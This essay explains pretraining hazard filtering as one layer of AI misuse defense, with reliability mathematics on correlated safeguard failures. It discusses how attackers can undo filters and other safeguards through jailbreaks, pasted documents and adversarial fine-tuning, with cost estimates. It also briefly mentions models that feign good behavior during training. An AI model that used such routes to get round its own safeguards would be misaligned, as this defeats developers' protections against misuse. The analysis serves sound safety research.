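# Pretraining hazard filtering as one layer of defense in depth

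## What is pretraining hazard filtering, and why might an imperfect filter still help?

Pretraining hazard filtering means removing text judged to teach a dangerous capability from the data on which a language model first trains. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons might remove papers on certain kinds of virology, hoping that the finished model will offer little help on the subject no matter how a user asks. Filtering is one of several safeguards against misuse. Hardly anyone claims that such a filter catches everything, but people disagree about how much an imperfect one helps.

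Some developers already filter hazardous material from training data. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), describes reusing filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from the earlier GPT-4o. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find harmful material of the same four kinds and trained models from scratch on the remaining data. The practice has since spread to hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports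 that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

### What each safeguard acts on

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Most of what a model can later recall about history, programming or viruses comes from this stage. In *Deep Ignorance*, the most prominent study in the public debate on filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

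Nobody can read a corpus of that size, so the sorting has to be automatic. O'Brien and colleagues did it in two steps. First, software searched every document for terms typical of the papers they wanted to exclude, using a list that a language model had drawn up. About nine in ten documents contained too few of these terms to need further review and passed. A small classifier, trained on labeled examples, then scored the remaining documents and removed those above a threshold. A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and discard everything the word list catches, but this removes more harmless biology. The stricter any filter is, the less hazardous text it misses and the more ordinary science it removes. A filter can also remove pieces smaller than a whole document, as the title of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) indicates.

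The other common safeguards come after pretraining. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights. An attacker can try to reach that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers anyway, or with adversarial fine-tuning, further training meant to restore or add a capability. Input and output classifiers are separate detectors that check requests and answers while people use the model and block what looks harmful. Access controls are the rules and technical barriers that determine who may use a model or hold its weights, and with which safeguards on. For example, a vetted biosecurity laboratory might get a version that discusses advanced virology, while the general public gets one that declines.

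These safeguards act on different things, which is a large part of the case for filtering. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that refusals and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs but "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model." Access controls also leave the knowledge in place and limit who can ask for it. Filtering aims to keep the knowledge out of the weights, so that a successful jailbreak would expose little. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language companion to the study it led, explains that a model that has never learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses.

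Filtering has a drawback that follows from the same property. Anthropic calls it a "blunt instrument", because one filtered training run yields one model with one fixed set of abilities, and a developer who wants a version with virology and a version without has to train twice. (The Anthropic post describes an experimental way around this, in which a model stores each sensitive subject in a compartment that the developer can delete or leave in place. The company has not applied it to any production model.)

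### Open weights, closed weights

The number of these layers a model has depends on how its developer releases it. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. CFG's *Beyond the binary* stresses that nobody can contain such a model after its release.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine has no reason to run the developer's classifiers, and access controls no longer apply once the model is downloaded. Refusal training stays in the weights, but the person who holds them can train it away. A filter's effect also stays in the weights, and an attacker who wants to undo it has to bring in outside material. This is why much of the interest in filtering comes from people who work on open models. The issue matters beyond that group because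 the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A filter may be one of four or more layers when a model runs behind a developer's service, while a downloaded model may have little besides the filter and some refusal training that will not last.

### Proxy knowledge

To check whether a filter worked, researchers test the model for proxy knowledge, which is harmless or less harmful knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind, because a public exam on weapon-making would itself be hazardous. In biology the usual exam is WMDP-Bio, part of a question set introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The benchmark's developers wrote questions about the precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous information, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. WMDP-Bio has roughly 1,200 multiple-choice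 questions with four options each. One of them asks which viral vector, a virus adapted to carry genes into cells, works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells.

Blind guessing gets a quarter of such questions right, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues noticed this and also built stricter versions of the exam, including one that leaves out questions other models could guess from the options alone. Even the stricter versions measure recall of facts, not whether a model could guide a novice through laboratory work, and a low score is indirect evidence about the dangerous material for which the exam is a proxy.

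### The objection from ignorance

A filtered model is safe only while it lacks the hazardous material, and anyone who has that material can supply it. The simplest way is to paste a relevant paper into the prompt. A search tool can also fetch the paper. Both are forms of in-context retrieval, in which the model uses information in front of it that it need not have learned. An attacker with more skill can fine-tune the model on a collection of such papers. A sufficiently capable model might also work out some of the missing material from general chemistry and biology, which no filter can remove without ruining the model for science. The attacker doesn't have to defeat the filter in any of these cases, because it was applied to the training data months earlier and plays no further part. This is why filtering is compared to security through obscurity, meaning protection that depends on an attacker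 not knowing how a system works or where its weaknesses lie.

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, gave a developer's version of the objection on X in 2026. Wei agreed that jailbreaks and stolen weights would matter much less if models knew little about dangerous topics. But Anthropic had found, Wei wrote, that removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do in those fields, and that broader removal gave mixed results. More effective filtering would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. Wei expected the problem to grow as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering with that in mind too, but still did not get enough assurance against misuse. The company preferred classifiers, which it can update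 when a new attack appears. Wei did not rule out filtering for subjects with few beneficial uses.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account and then asked for the evidence behind it. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a pipeline with several stages, and whether it had run the experiments in question or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether it had replaced the discarded documents with harmless biology, a choice he had found to matter a good deal. Wei's post doesn't include these details. Wei is well placed to know, but outsiders can't judge how widely the conclusion applies without seeing the method.

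O'Brien also questioned whether one model has to serve everyone. If only a small group of scientists needs advanced virology, and the risk of misuse comes mostly from the general public, a developer could pretrain a model on filtered data, give it to nearly everyone, and train a second copy further on the removed material for registered biologists. The filter would then work alongside access controls. O'Brien added that developers of closed models can debate such trade-offs only because they have other safeguards.

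Another participant in the discussion of Wei's post took the objection further. Even if a filter kept all the dangerous knowledge out of the weights and harmed nothing else, the model could still look that knowledge up. To guard against that, a developer would need a model trained not to misuse what it finds, or a monitor that catches misuse as it happens. The participant argued that a developer with either of these wouldn't need the filter.

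This argument is better than the objection that filters leak, because it would hold even if they did not. But it holds only if the trained restraint or the monitor is close to reliable. If either one sometimes fails, whether a filter adds anything depends on which failures it would catch.

O'Brien, one of filtering's leading researchers, has since come to accept much of the objection for open-weight models. A footnote in *Deep Ignorance* had played down the search-tool problem, reasoning that a person with a search tool could look things up directly, so the model would add little. By the autumn of 2026, O'Brien regarded that reasoning as outdated because AI agents, unlike the earlier chatbots, give a great deal of help even to people who already have the skills and sources. O'Brien also worried that the paper had been too optimistic, and that companies were treating filtering as a robust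 solution for open-weight models when an attacker could still fine-tune them or supply the missing information in context.

### The reply, in three premises

Defenders of filtering mostly do not deny any of this. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum essay that argues for leaving out material on cyberattacks and biological risk, explicitly does not claim that this would eliminate all risks from future models. O'Brien and colleagues defended filtering from the start as part of defense in depth, the use of several safeguards so that if some fail, the rest still prevent harm. This is a standard principle of safety engineering, illustrated by the Swiss-cheese model, in which an accident happens only when the holes in several slices line up. AI developers have widely adopted it. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes them combining refusal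 training with input and output filters and with tracking tools after release.

One could invoke defense in depth to support any measure, even a useless one, so the appeal does not settle much by itself. It supports pretraining hazard filtering only if three claims are true: an imperfect filter can still be useful, the filter makes an attack meaningfully harder, and it fails for different reasons than the other layers do. One can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

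The claim that a leaky filter can be useful needs testing, because it depends on how protection declines as hazardous text slips through. Protection might decline gradually, in which case removing most of the text gives most of the benefit. Or there might be a threshold, with a capable model reconstructing the subject from a small remainder, so that a filter that catches nine documents in ten performs about as well as no filter. Evidence that a leaky filter helps would be models that stay clearly weaker on the hazardous subject even though some of the text got through, and stay about as good at everything else. Evidence against it would be a steep recovery from small leaks, or a filter that works only after removing so much neighboring science that no developer would use it. Wei's account, if it holds in general, points toward the second of these.

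Attacker cost covers the money, time, data, skill and risk of exposure that a successful attack requires. The premise holds only if filtering makes the attackers in question need more of something they are short of. A few more hours of rented computing would stop almost nobody who had already learned to fine-tune a model, but having to assemble an expert collection of dangerous papers might stop many people. Testing the premise therefore requires comparing what it takes to get the capability out of a filtered model and an unfiltered one, counting the easiest attack and not just the one the researchers tried. If pasting in a single public document restores the capability, the premise is doubtful whatever the fine-tuning results. It would also be doubtful if one skilled person could restore the capability to an open-weight model and post the result, because later attackers would not have to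 repeat the work.

In principle, the layers fail for different reasons. A disguised request may get past a classifier, and a jailbreak may get past refusal training, but neither gives the model facts it never learned. An attacker can defeat the filter by supplying those facts, but that doesn't in itself hide the request from a classifier. To test whether the layers fail separately in practice, researchers would have to run the same attacks against several of them and see whether attacks that beat one tend to beat the others. If a filter stops a fair share of what the classifiers and refusals miss, that would be evidence that they do. A single condition that removes several layers together would be evidence against it. Releasing a model's weights is an obvious candidate, since it removes the classifiers and access controls at once and leaves the filter facing an attacker who can quickly fine-tune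 the model and give it documents.

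## When do several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one?

Engineers had to think about whether safeguards fail separately long before anyone trained a language model. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recount in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that the fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the breakup of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch, held.

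The switch is a good argument for having many layers, but simply counting them is misleading, because one accident defeated all three of the other mechanisms. An engineer who assumed that the mechanisms would fail independently would have thought such a joint failure very unlikely.

### From reactors to Swiss cheese

The civilian nuclear industry made layering an explicit principle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition of defense in depth, which Ee and colleagues quote, calls for independent and redundant layers "so that no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon." In a reactor, the layers include physical barriers, access controls and emergency response. Aviation, chemical plants and computer security have similar schemes, sometimes under other names. In these fields, failure is very damaging, the systems are complex, and nobody can list in advance everything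 that might go wrong.

Most people now associate this idea with the Swiss-cheese model of the British psychologist James Reason. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a University of New Mexico course for medical staff, dates the model to 1990. Reason also set it out in a short British Medical Journal article in 2000. PSNet's *Human error* (2015) summarizes that article as contrasting blaming individuals for mistakes with examining the conditions in which they work. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model's development over about ten years and credits John Wreathall with directly influencing it.

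Some accident researchers criticize the Swiss cheese model. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement, reports complaints that Reason's model is too simple and portrays complex systems as static. For judging a set of safeguards, a more basic limitation is that the model contains no numbers. The New Mexico course teaches that the holes in several slices usually do not line up, but how often they do depends on the slices and can't be determined from the picture.

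Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that Google DeepMind appeals to defense in depth in its plans against misuse and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles.

### The multiplication rule

An invented example illustrates the principle. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous biological help from a company's closed-weight model. The company's classifier fails to stop 100 of them, a miss rate of 10 percent. The company has also filtered the model's training data. In 300 of the 1,000 attempts, the filtered model would still help the attacker if nothing blocked the exchange, perhaps because the attacker pastes in the missing material. The filter's miss rate is therefore 30 percent.

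An attack succeeds only if both layers miss it. If the filter does as well on the 100 attacks that get past the classifier as it does on attacks in general, the model is still useful in 30 of them. The joint miss rate is then 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3 percent. Adding this rather leaky filter cuts the number of successful attacks by 70 percent.

Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, and all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion times. But if the safeguards all fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still one in ten, and the last nine add no protection.

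The rule holds only if attacks that get past one layer are stopped by the next as often as any other attacks would be. There is often reason to doubt this. The 100 attacks that got past the classifier are not a random sample of the 1,000. A disproportionate share may have come from skilled attackers, who may also know how to get around a filter.

### What correlation does to the sum

To correct the rule, we can give each attack two scores, one for the classifier and one for the filter, where 1 means the layer misses the attack and 0 means it stops it. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both layers miss, so the joint miss rate is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The joint miss rate is therefore the product of the two layers' miss rates plus the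 covariance of their scores. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) uses this equation for a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins.

Covariance is awkward to interpret because its possible size depends on the miss rates. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two columns of ones and zeros, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the correlation coefficient φ. Rearranged, the formula for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ is

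joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula is exact. In the example, the first term is 0.03 and the square root is about 0.137, so the result depends only on φ.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Share of the classifier's misses that the filter stops |
|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 3% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 8.5% | 15% |
| 0.51 | 10% | 0% |

With a φ of 0.4, the joint miss rate is about 8.5 percent, which is much worse than the 3 percent that independence gives but better than the 10 percent of the classifier alone. Positive correlation means that the filter does worse on the classifier's misses than on other attacks. But of every 100 attacks that would succeed against the classifier alone, the filter still stops 15. The filter adds no protection only if it fails on every attack that the classifier misses.

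In this example, the classifier misses 10 percent and the filter misses 30 percent. φ is about 0.51 when the filter catches nothing that the classifier misses. That is the highest value possible with these miss rates, because φ can reach 1 only if the two rates are equal. A reader who assumes that the scale runs to 1 could mistake 0.51 for a moderate correlation that leaves plenty of room for a second layer to help. Without the two miss rates, φ is therefore of little use in judging whether the second layer is worth having.

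Correlation also matters more as the layers get better. If two safeguards each miss one attack in a thousand and their misses are independent, about one attack in a million gets past both. A correlation (φ) of 0.1 raises that to about one in ten thousand, a hundred times as many. Littlewood and Strigini note that in some software experiments the covariance term was much larger than the product of the individual failure rates. The lower the joint miss rate someone calculates by multiplying individual rates, the more the result depends on independence.

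A developer choosing a second layer therefore can't simply pick the one with the lowest miss rate. Suppose the alternative to the filter is a second classifier that misses only 20 percent of attacks but works much like the first, so that φ is 0.5. The two classifiers together miss 8 percent. The filter misses more attacks on its own, but pairing it with the first classifier brings the total down to 3 percent if the two are independent. If the filter's φ is 0.4, the second classifier is slightly better. The case for filtering as a layer depends heavily on whether its φ is closer to 0 or to 0.4.

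### Twenty-seven programs and one mistake

Software engineers once hoped that components built separately by different people would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports new experiments with it now that language models have made programs easier to write. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner.

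In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, were told not to discuss the project, and could submit a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

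Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 127 tests, given their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

Programs from both universities shared failures, so having two universities made no obvious difference. Copying did not explain the result either. The students made the same mistakes because certain parts of the problem were easy to get wrong in the same way. One condition required the program to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at the chosen vertex is 180 degrees, when the vertex is the middle point, or zero, when it is an end point. More than one student handled only one of these cases. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson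 found involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing from their result. They had studied one application, the programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They did not conclude that N-version programming was useless, but its proponents attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they complained of inaccurate accounts of their work.

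*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that when Knight and Leveson formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups, however, were less reliable than some of the individual programs. The experiment therefore supports layering but undermines the multiplication rule.

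### Difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that stricter separation or more varied programmers would not cure the straight-line mistake. They assumed perfect isolation, meaning that for any given input, one program's failure has no bearing on whether another fails. Even then, programs fail together more often than the multiplication rule predicts, as long as some inputs are harder than others.

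Two events can happen together more often than the multiplication rule predicts, even when neither affects the other. For example, two coins might each come up tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the condition is chosen at random and both coins are tossed, each comes up tails half the time, so the multiplication rule gives a 25 percent chance of two tails. The true chance is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 26 percent. It is higher because seeing one coin come up tails makes it more likely that the second condition applies, which makes tails more likely on the other coin.

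For programs, the difficulty of an input is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. The chance that two versions both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of difficulty across inputs. This extra term is positive unless every input is equally hard, which hardly ever happens, and it can be very large. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which most inputs were easy and a few were hard. Majority voting among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than a hundred thousandfold.

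A classifier and a filter are much less alike than two student programs, but they can still fail together more often than the multiplication rule implies if the same attacks are hard for both. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 attacks come from novices and 200 from experts. The classifier misses 20 of the novices' attacks and 80 of the experts', for a total of 100 as before. The filtered model remains useful in 160 of the novices' attacks (20 percent) and 140 of the experts' (70 percent), for a total of 300 as before. If the layers fail independently within each group, the model is useful in 4 of the 20 novice attacks that get past the classifier and in 56 of the 80 expert attacks that do. The total is 60, twice the 30 that the multiplication rule gives for the whole set, although neither safeguard influences the other.

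Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, so that an input that is hard under one method may be easy under the other. Littlewood and colleagues explain that the variance is then replaced by the covariance between the two patterns of difficulty, which can be zero or negative. If it is negative, the pair does better than the multiplication rule predicts. Littlewood and Strigini cite experimental work in which different procedures for finding software faults complemented each other better than they would if they were independent.

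Littlewood and Strigini distinguish keeping components separate from tailored diversity, in which a designer makes each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Pretraining filtering arguably fits this description, since disguising a request to fool a classifier does not help an attacker get around the filtering. Whether the safeguards of real models behave this way has to be measured. The theory shows only that they can, and that building the layers separately is not enough to ensure it.

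### Shared failures in AI alignment

Dung and Mai applied this concern to AI in October 2025. They took seven alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and asked which of seven general conditions might defeat each one. The conditions included a sudden jump in capability, a model that learns early in training to feign good behavior, and training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

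Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model are all easy for developers to adopt, but they share most of their weaknesses. In Dung and Mai's table, the same five conditions threaten all three. Dung and Mai attribute this to the fact that all three adjust a pretrained model in broadly the same way and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Two other techniques complement each other better: debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal processing and includes circuit breaking. Only dangerous generalization from training clearly threatens both.

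Dung and Mai analyze alignment techniques, not data filtering or classifiers, and they worry more about AI systems misbehaving than about people misusing them. They also reason from how the techniques work instead of measuring failures, so they can identify a condition that makes two techniques vulnerable, but not how often both fail when it occurs. Some of their judgments are also shaky. For example, they attribute two weaknesses to iterated amplification in the text but mark it as free of them in the table. They call the analysis exploratory, which seems right.

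Their practical advice does carry over to filtering, because it follows from the arithmetic. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that shares weaknesses with the techniques already in use. The choice between the leaky filter and the second classifier is an example. Techniques that act on a model at the same stage and in the same way share weaknesses, and filtering acts at a different stage from refusal training and classifiers. This is some reason to expect it to fail differently, though the bomber over Goldsboro showed that one event can still defeat mechanisms that have little else in common.

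### An attacker who looks for the holes

The discussion so far has treated attacks as if they arrived at random, like radar readings or equipment faults. Reason designed his model for accidents, which don't adapt to safeguards, but someone who wants a weapon may test each safeguard in turn, learn what it misses, and build an attack that gets past all of them. Layers whose failures are uncorrelated across ordinary attacks may then fail together. If the attacker is capable enough, adding weak layers may achieve very little. A dozen consumer security products won't keep out an intelligence agency that knows of an unpublished flaw in the operating system, and the effort spent on them might have gone into one layer that could.

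Littlewood and Strigini considered an older form of this objection, that anyone who can defeat one defense can easily defeat a second copy of it. They answered that it depends on the attack, using the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses. If an attacker has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server, breaking into all 13 takes about 13 times the effort of breaking into one. If all 13 run software with the same hidden back door, breaking into the other 12 after the first takes almost no extra effort. And if corrupting one server is enough to subvert the rest, having more servers doesn't help.

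They also argued that probability still applies when attacks are deliberate. The attacker is uncertain about the system, and the defender is uncertain about what the attacker will try and when. For the defender, the arrival of the next new kind of successful attack is therefore still a matter of chance. They conceded that this changes once someone finds a hole, because intruders may then exploit it intensively until the defender closes it.

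An average miss rate depends on the mix of attacks, which attackers partly control. In the example with novices and experts, 6 percent of all attacks succeeded. But a novice who learns the experts' methods joins a group for which the classifier misses 40 percent of attacks, the filter misses 70 percent, and 28 percent succeed. If an expert finds an attack that always works and publishes it, the success rate for anyone who can copy it approaches 100 percent. Measuring φ on last month's attacks would not have revealed either change.

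So the objection shows that we can't use an average joint miss rate to forecast what a determined attacker will achieve. But a second layer can still help, because the attacker needs an attack that both layers miss, and there are no more of those than attacks that the classifier alone misses. Against an attacker who can find the easiest successful attack, the second layer helps only if that attack now takes more effort than the easiest one did before. Suppose somebody has a jailbreak that always gets past the classifier. If the pretraining data was filtered, they also need the material that was removed. The filter makes no difference to someone who already has that material, but it stops someone who doesn't have it and can't get it. Whether this extra requirement adds to the attacker's effort or multiplies it is a separate question.

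Even a modest reduction in the overlap can delay someone who has to search blindly. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, at least one of fifty attempts will almost certainly succeed. At 3 percent, the chance of at least one success in fifty is about 78 percent. That alone is little protection against a patient attacker, but it gives a monitor more failed attempts to notice. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better, and one who runs an open-weight model at home can try as often as the hardware allows.

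A developer can get a firmer answer by recording how each layer performs against each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini complained that testers of intrusion detectors often published only averages, and they showed how to use results broken down by type. Within any one type, two layers together can't miss more attacks than the better layer misses alone. Adding up these limits gives a ceiling on the joint miss rate, however strongly the layers' failures are correlated.

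For the novices and experts above, the ceiling is still 10 percent, because the classifier outperforms the filter in both groups. But suppose the 200 expert attacks are of two types. In 100 of them, the attacker disguises the request and supplies no documents. The classifier misses 60 of these, and the filtered model is useful in 40. In the other 100, the attacker supplies documents but doesn't disguise the request. The classifier misses 20 of these, and the filtered model is useful in all of them. The totals are the same as before, but the filter now outperforms the classifier on the disguised attacks, so the ceiling falls from 10 percent to 8.

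The same breakdown shows that the filter also helps somewhat against an adaptive attacker. Without the filter, an attacker free to choose among these methods would disguise the request and succeed 60 percent of the time. With the filter, that method works at most 40 percent of the time and supplying documents openly works 20 percent of the time, so the attacker's best option is less successful whatever the value of φ. This improvement lasts until somebody works out how to disguise the documents as well.

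## How much does filtering raise the cost of obtaining hazardous capability?

Researchers have reversed the effects of filtering, at least by some measures, using computing power that would cost between a fraction of a cent and about $80 to rent. These figures exclude the cost of finding suitable training text, which could be much larger. They also come from experiments that removed different subjects from different models and used different definitions of reversal. The best-known experiment did not report a full reversal.

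### Fifty dollars of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from 15,231 biology papers that experts had selected as examples of proxy knowledge. They used an open-weight model from Meta to pick out technical terms, and the finished list had 6,178, including "viral assembly" and "phlebovirus". The strictest version of the filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main part of pretraining. In a check against labeled documents, the list caught 98 percent of the proxy material, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not proxy material.

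A less strict version sent the flagged documents to the classifier. Building and running this two-step filter took 0.83 percent as much compute as training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

| | No filter | Word list only | Word list, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Biology questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
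| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the exam with hidden options, in which the model never sees the four answers together and software picks the one the model rates most probable. The gentler filter protected about as well as the strict one, even though it kept nearly half of the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining. This is evidence that a filter need not remove everything near a hazardous subject, but only modest evidence, because the classifier was set to discard documents on slight suspicion.

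The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge. They used the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. (Each step adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of text.) Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. In nearly every comparison, filtering resisted fine-tuning better than circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' proxy knowledge.

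O'Brien and colleagues report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, but it is unclear whether this covers one attack or all four. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume that it covers all four, and a rough calculation supports this. Pretraining one of the models on 550 billion tokens took about 15,600 chip-hours on the slightly older H100. An attack uses about 1/1,800 as many tokens, so it should take about 9 chip-hours. Four attacks should then take about 35 chip-hours, close to the 34 used by two chips in 17 hours. Maiwald and colleagues price an H200 at $5 an hour and one attack at about $50. At their H100 price of $4 an hour, pretraining the model from scratch would cost more than $60,000.

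The largest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried used 305 million tokens and cost $50, and they concede that it was small in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues write that an attack of this size recovered the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues do not report that it did. If the filtered models were still behind after the attack, catching up by the same method costs more than $50. A better method might cost less, and O'Brien and colleagues think other attacks would probably get more capability out of their models.

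O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be an attacker's main obstacle. Because the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make, they infer that a good collection for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That inference seems weak. The $200,000 also paid for exam questions and material on other subjects, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. An attacker could sort such papers automatically, much as a developer does when building a filter. However, actual hazardous documents may be harder to find than WMDP's proxies, and a novice may not recognize them. O'Brien and colleagues also say it is not well understood how the effort put into such a collection relates to what a model learns from it.

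### Anthropic's 33 percent

Chen and colleagues reported that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP questions by "33% relative". The accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which is less than three points and about 9 percent of the original score. The larger figure comes from counting only the part of each score above chance, which is 25 percent:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

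The filtered model lost one third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, so the figure is right, and subtracting chance is sensible. But the unfiltered model was not far above chance, and each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points. Allowing for both margins, the reduction could plausibly be between 28 and 39 percent.

By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter produces a reduction of 42 percent on the multiple-choice exam and slightly more than 100 percent on the exam with hidden options. Both results are for the same model and subject, so differences between filters' percentage reductions may reflect differences in exam format.

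Anthropic's experiment also shows how hard it is to predict which filter will work. Chen and colleagues built six detectors of harmful text, and a large model given written instructions did best on test documents. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect this happened because the test documents were synthetic and differed too much from real ones. They settled on the smaller classifier alone.

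They measured how much knowledge a filter removes but did not try to restore it. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to restore it, which they acknowledge in calling for tests of fine-tuning.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The largest estimate of filtering's effect comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford. They could not afford to train models big enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared discarding whole documents with filtering individual tokens. The more effective kind of token filtering replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

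Their measure is based on loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text. They took a filtered model's loss on medical articles and estimated how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model to the same loss. With token filtering, the estimate for the largest model was about 1/7,000 of the computing they had actually used. With document filtering, it was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering set larger models back further.

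The 7,000-fold ratio measures how far behind the filtered model is in compute before anyone attacks it, not how much more an attacker must spend. It is so large partly because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, a model whose loss is 56 percent too high would be 7,000-fold behind, and one whose loss is 19 percent too high would be 30-fold behind. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a similar conversion to measure what the developer gives up. It describes a method that confines hazardous knowledge to parameters a developer can later remove, with a loss of general knowledge equivalent to using 6 percent less compute.

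Filtering did reduce the models' medical knowledge, though. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams that the unfiltered model could partly answer. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one filtered model answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can all contribute.

The advantage of token filtering over document filtering shrank when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical articles. They counted the tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's medical loss, and compared the counts with that of a model treated with RMU, a method for removing knowledge after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. Token filtering's advantage over document filtering is therefore more than 200-fold by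 the compute measure, but only about 9-fold by the number of fine-tuning tokens, which is the measure that matters to an attacker.

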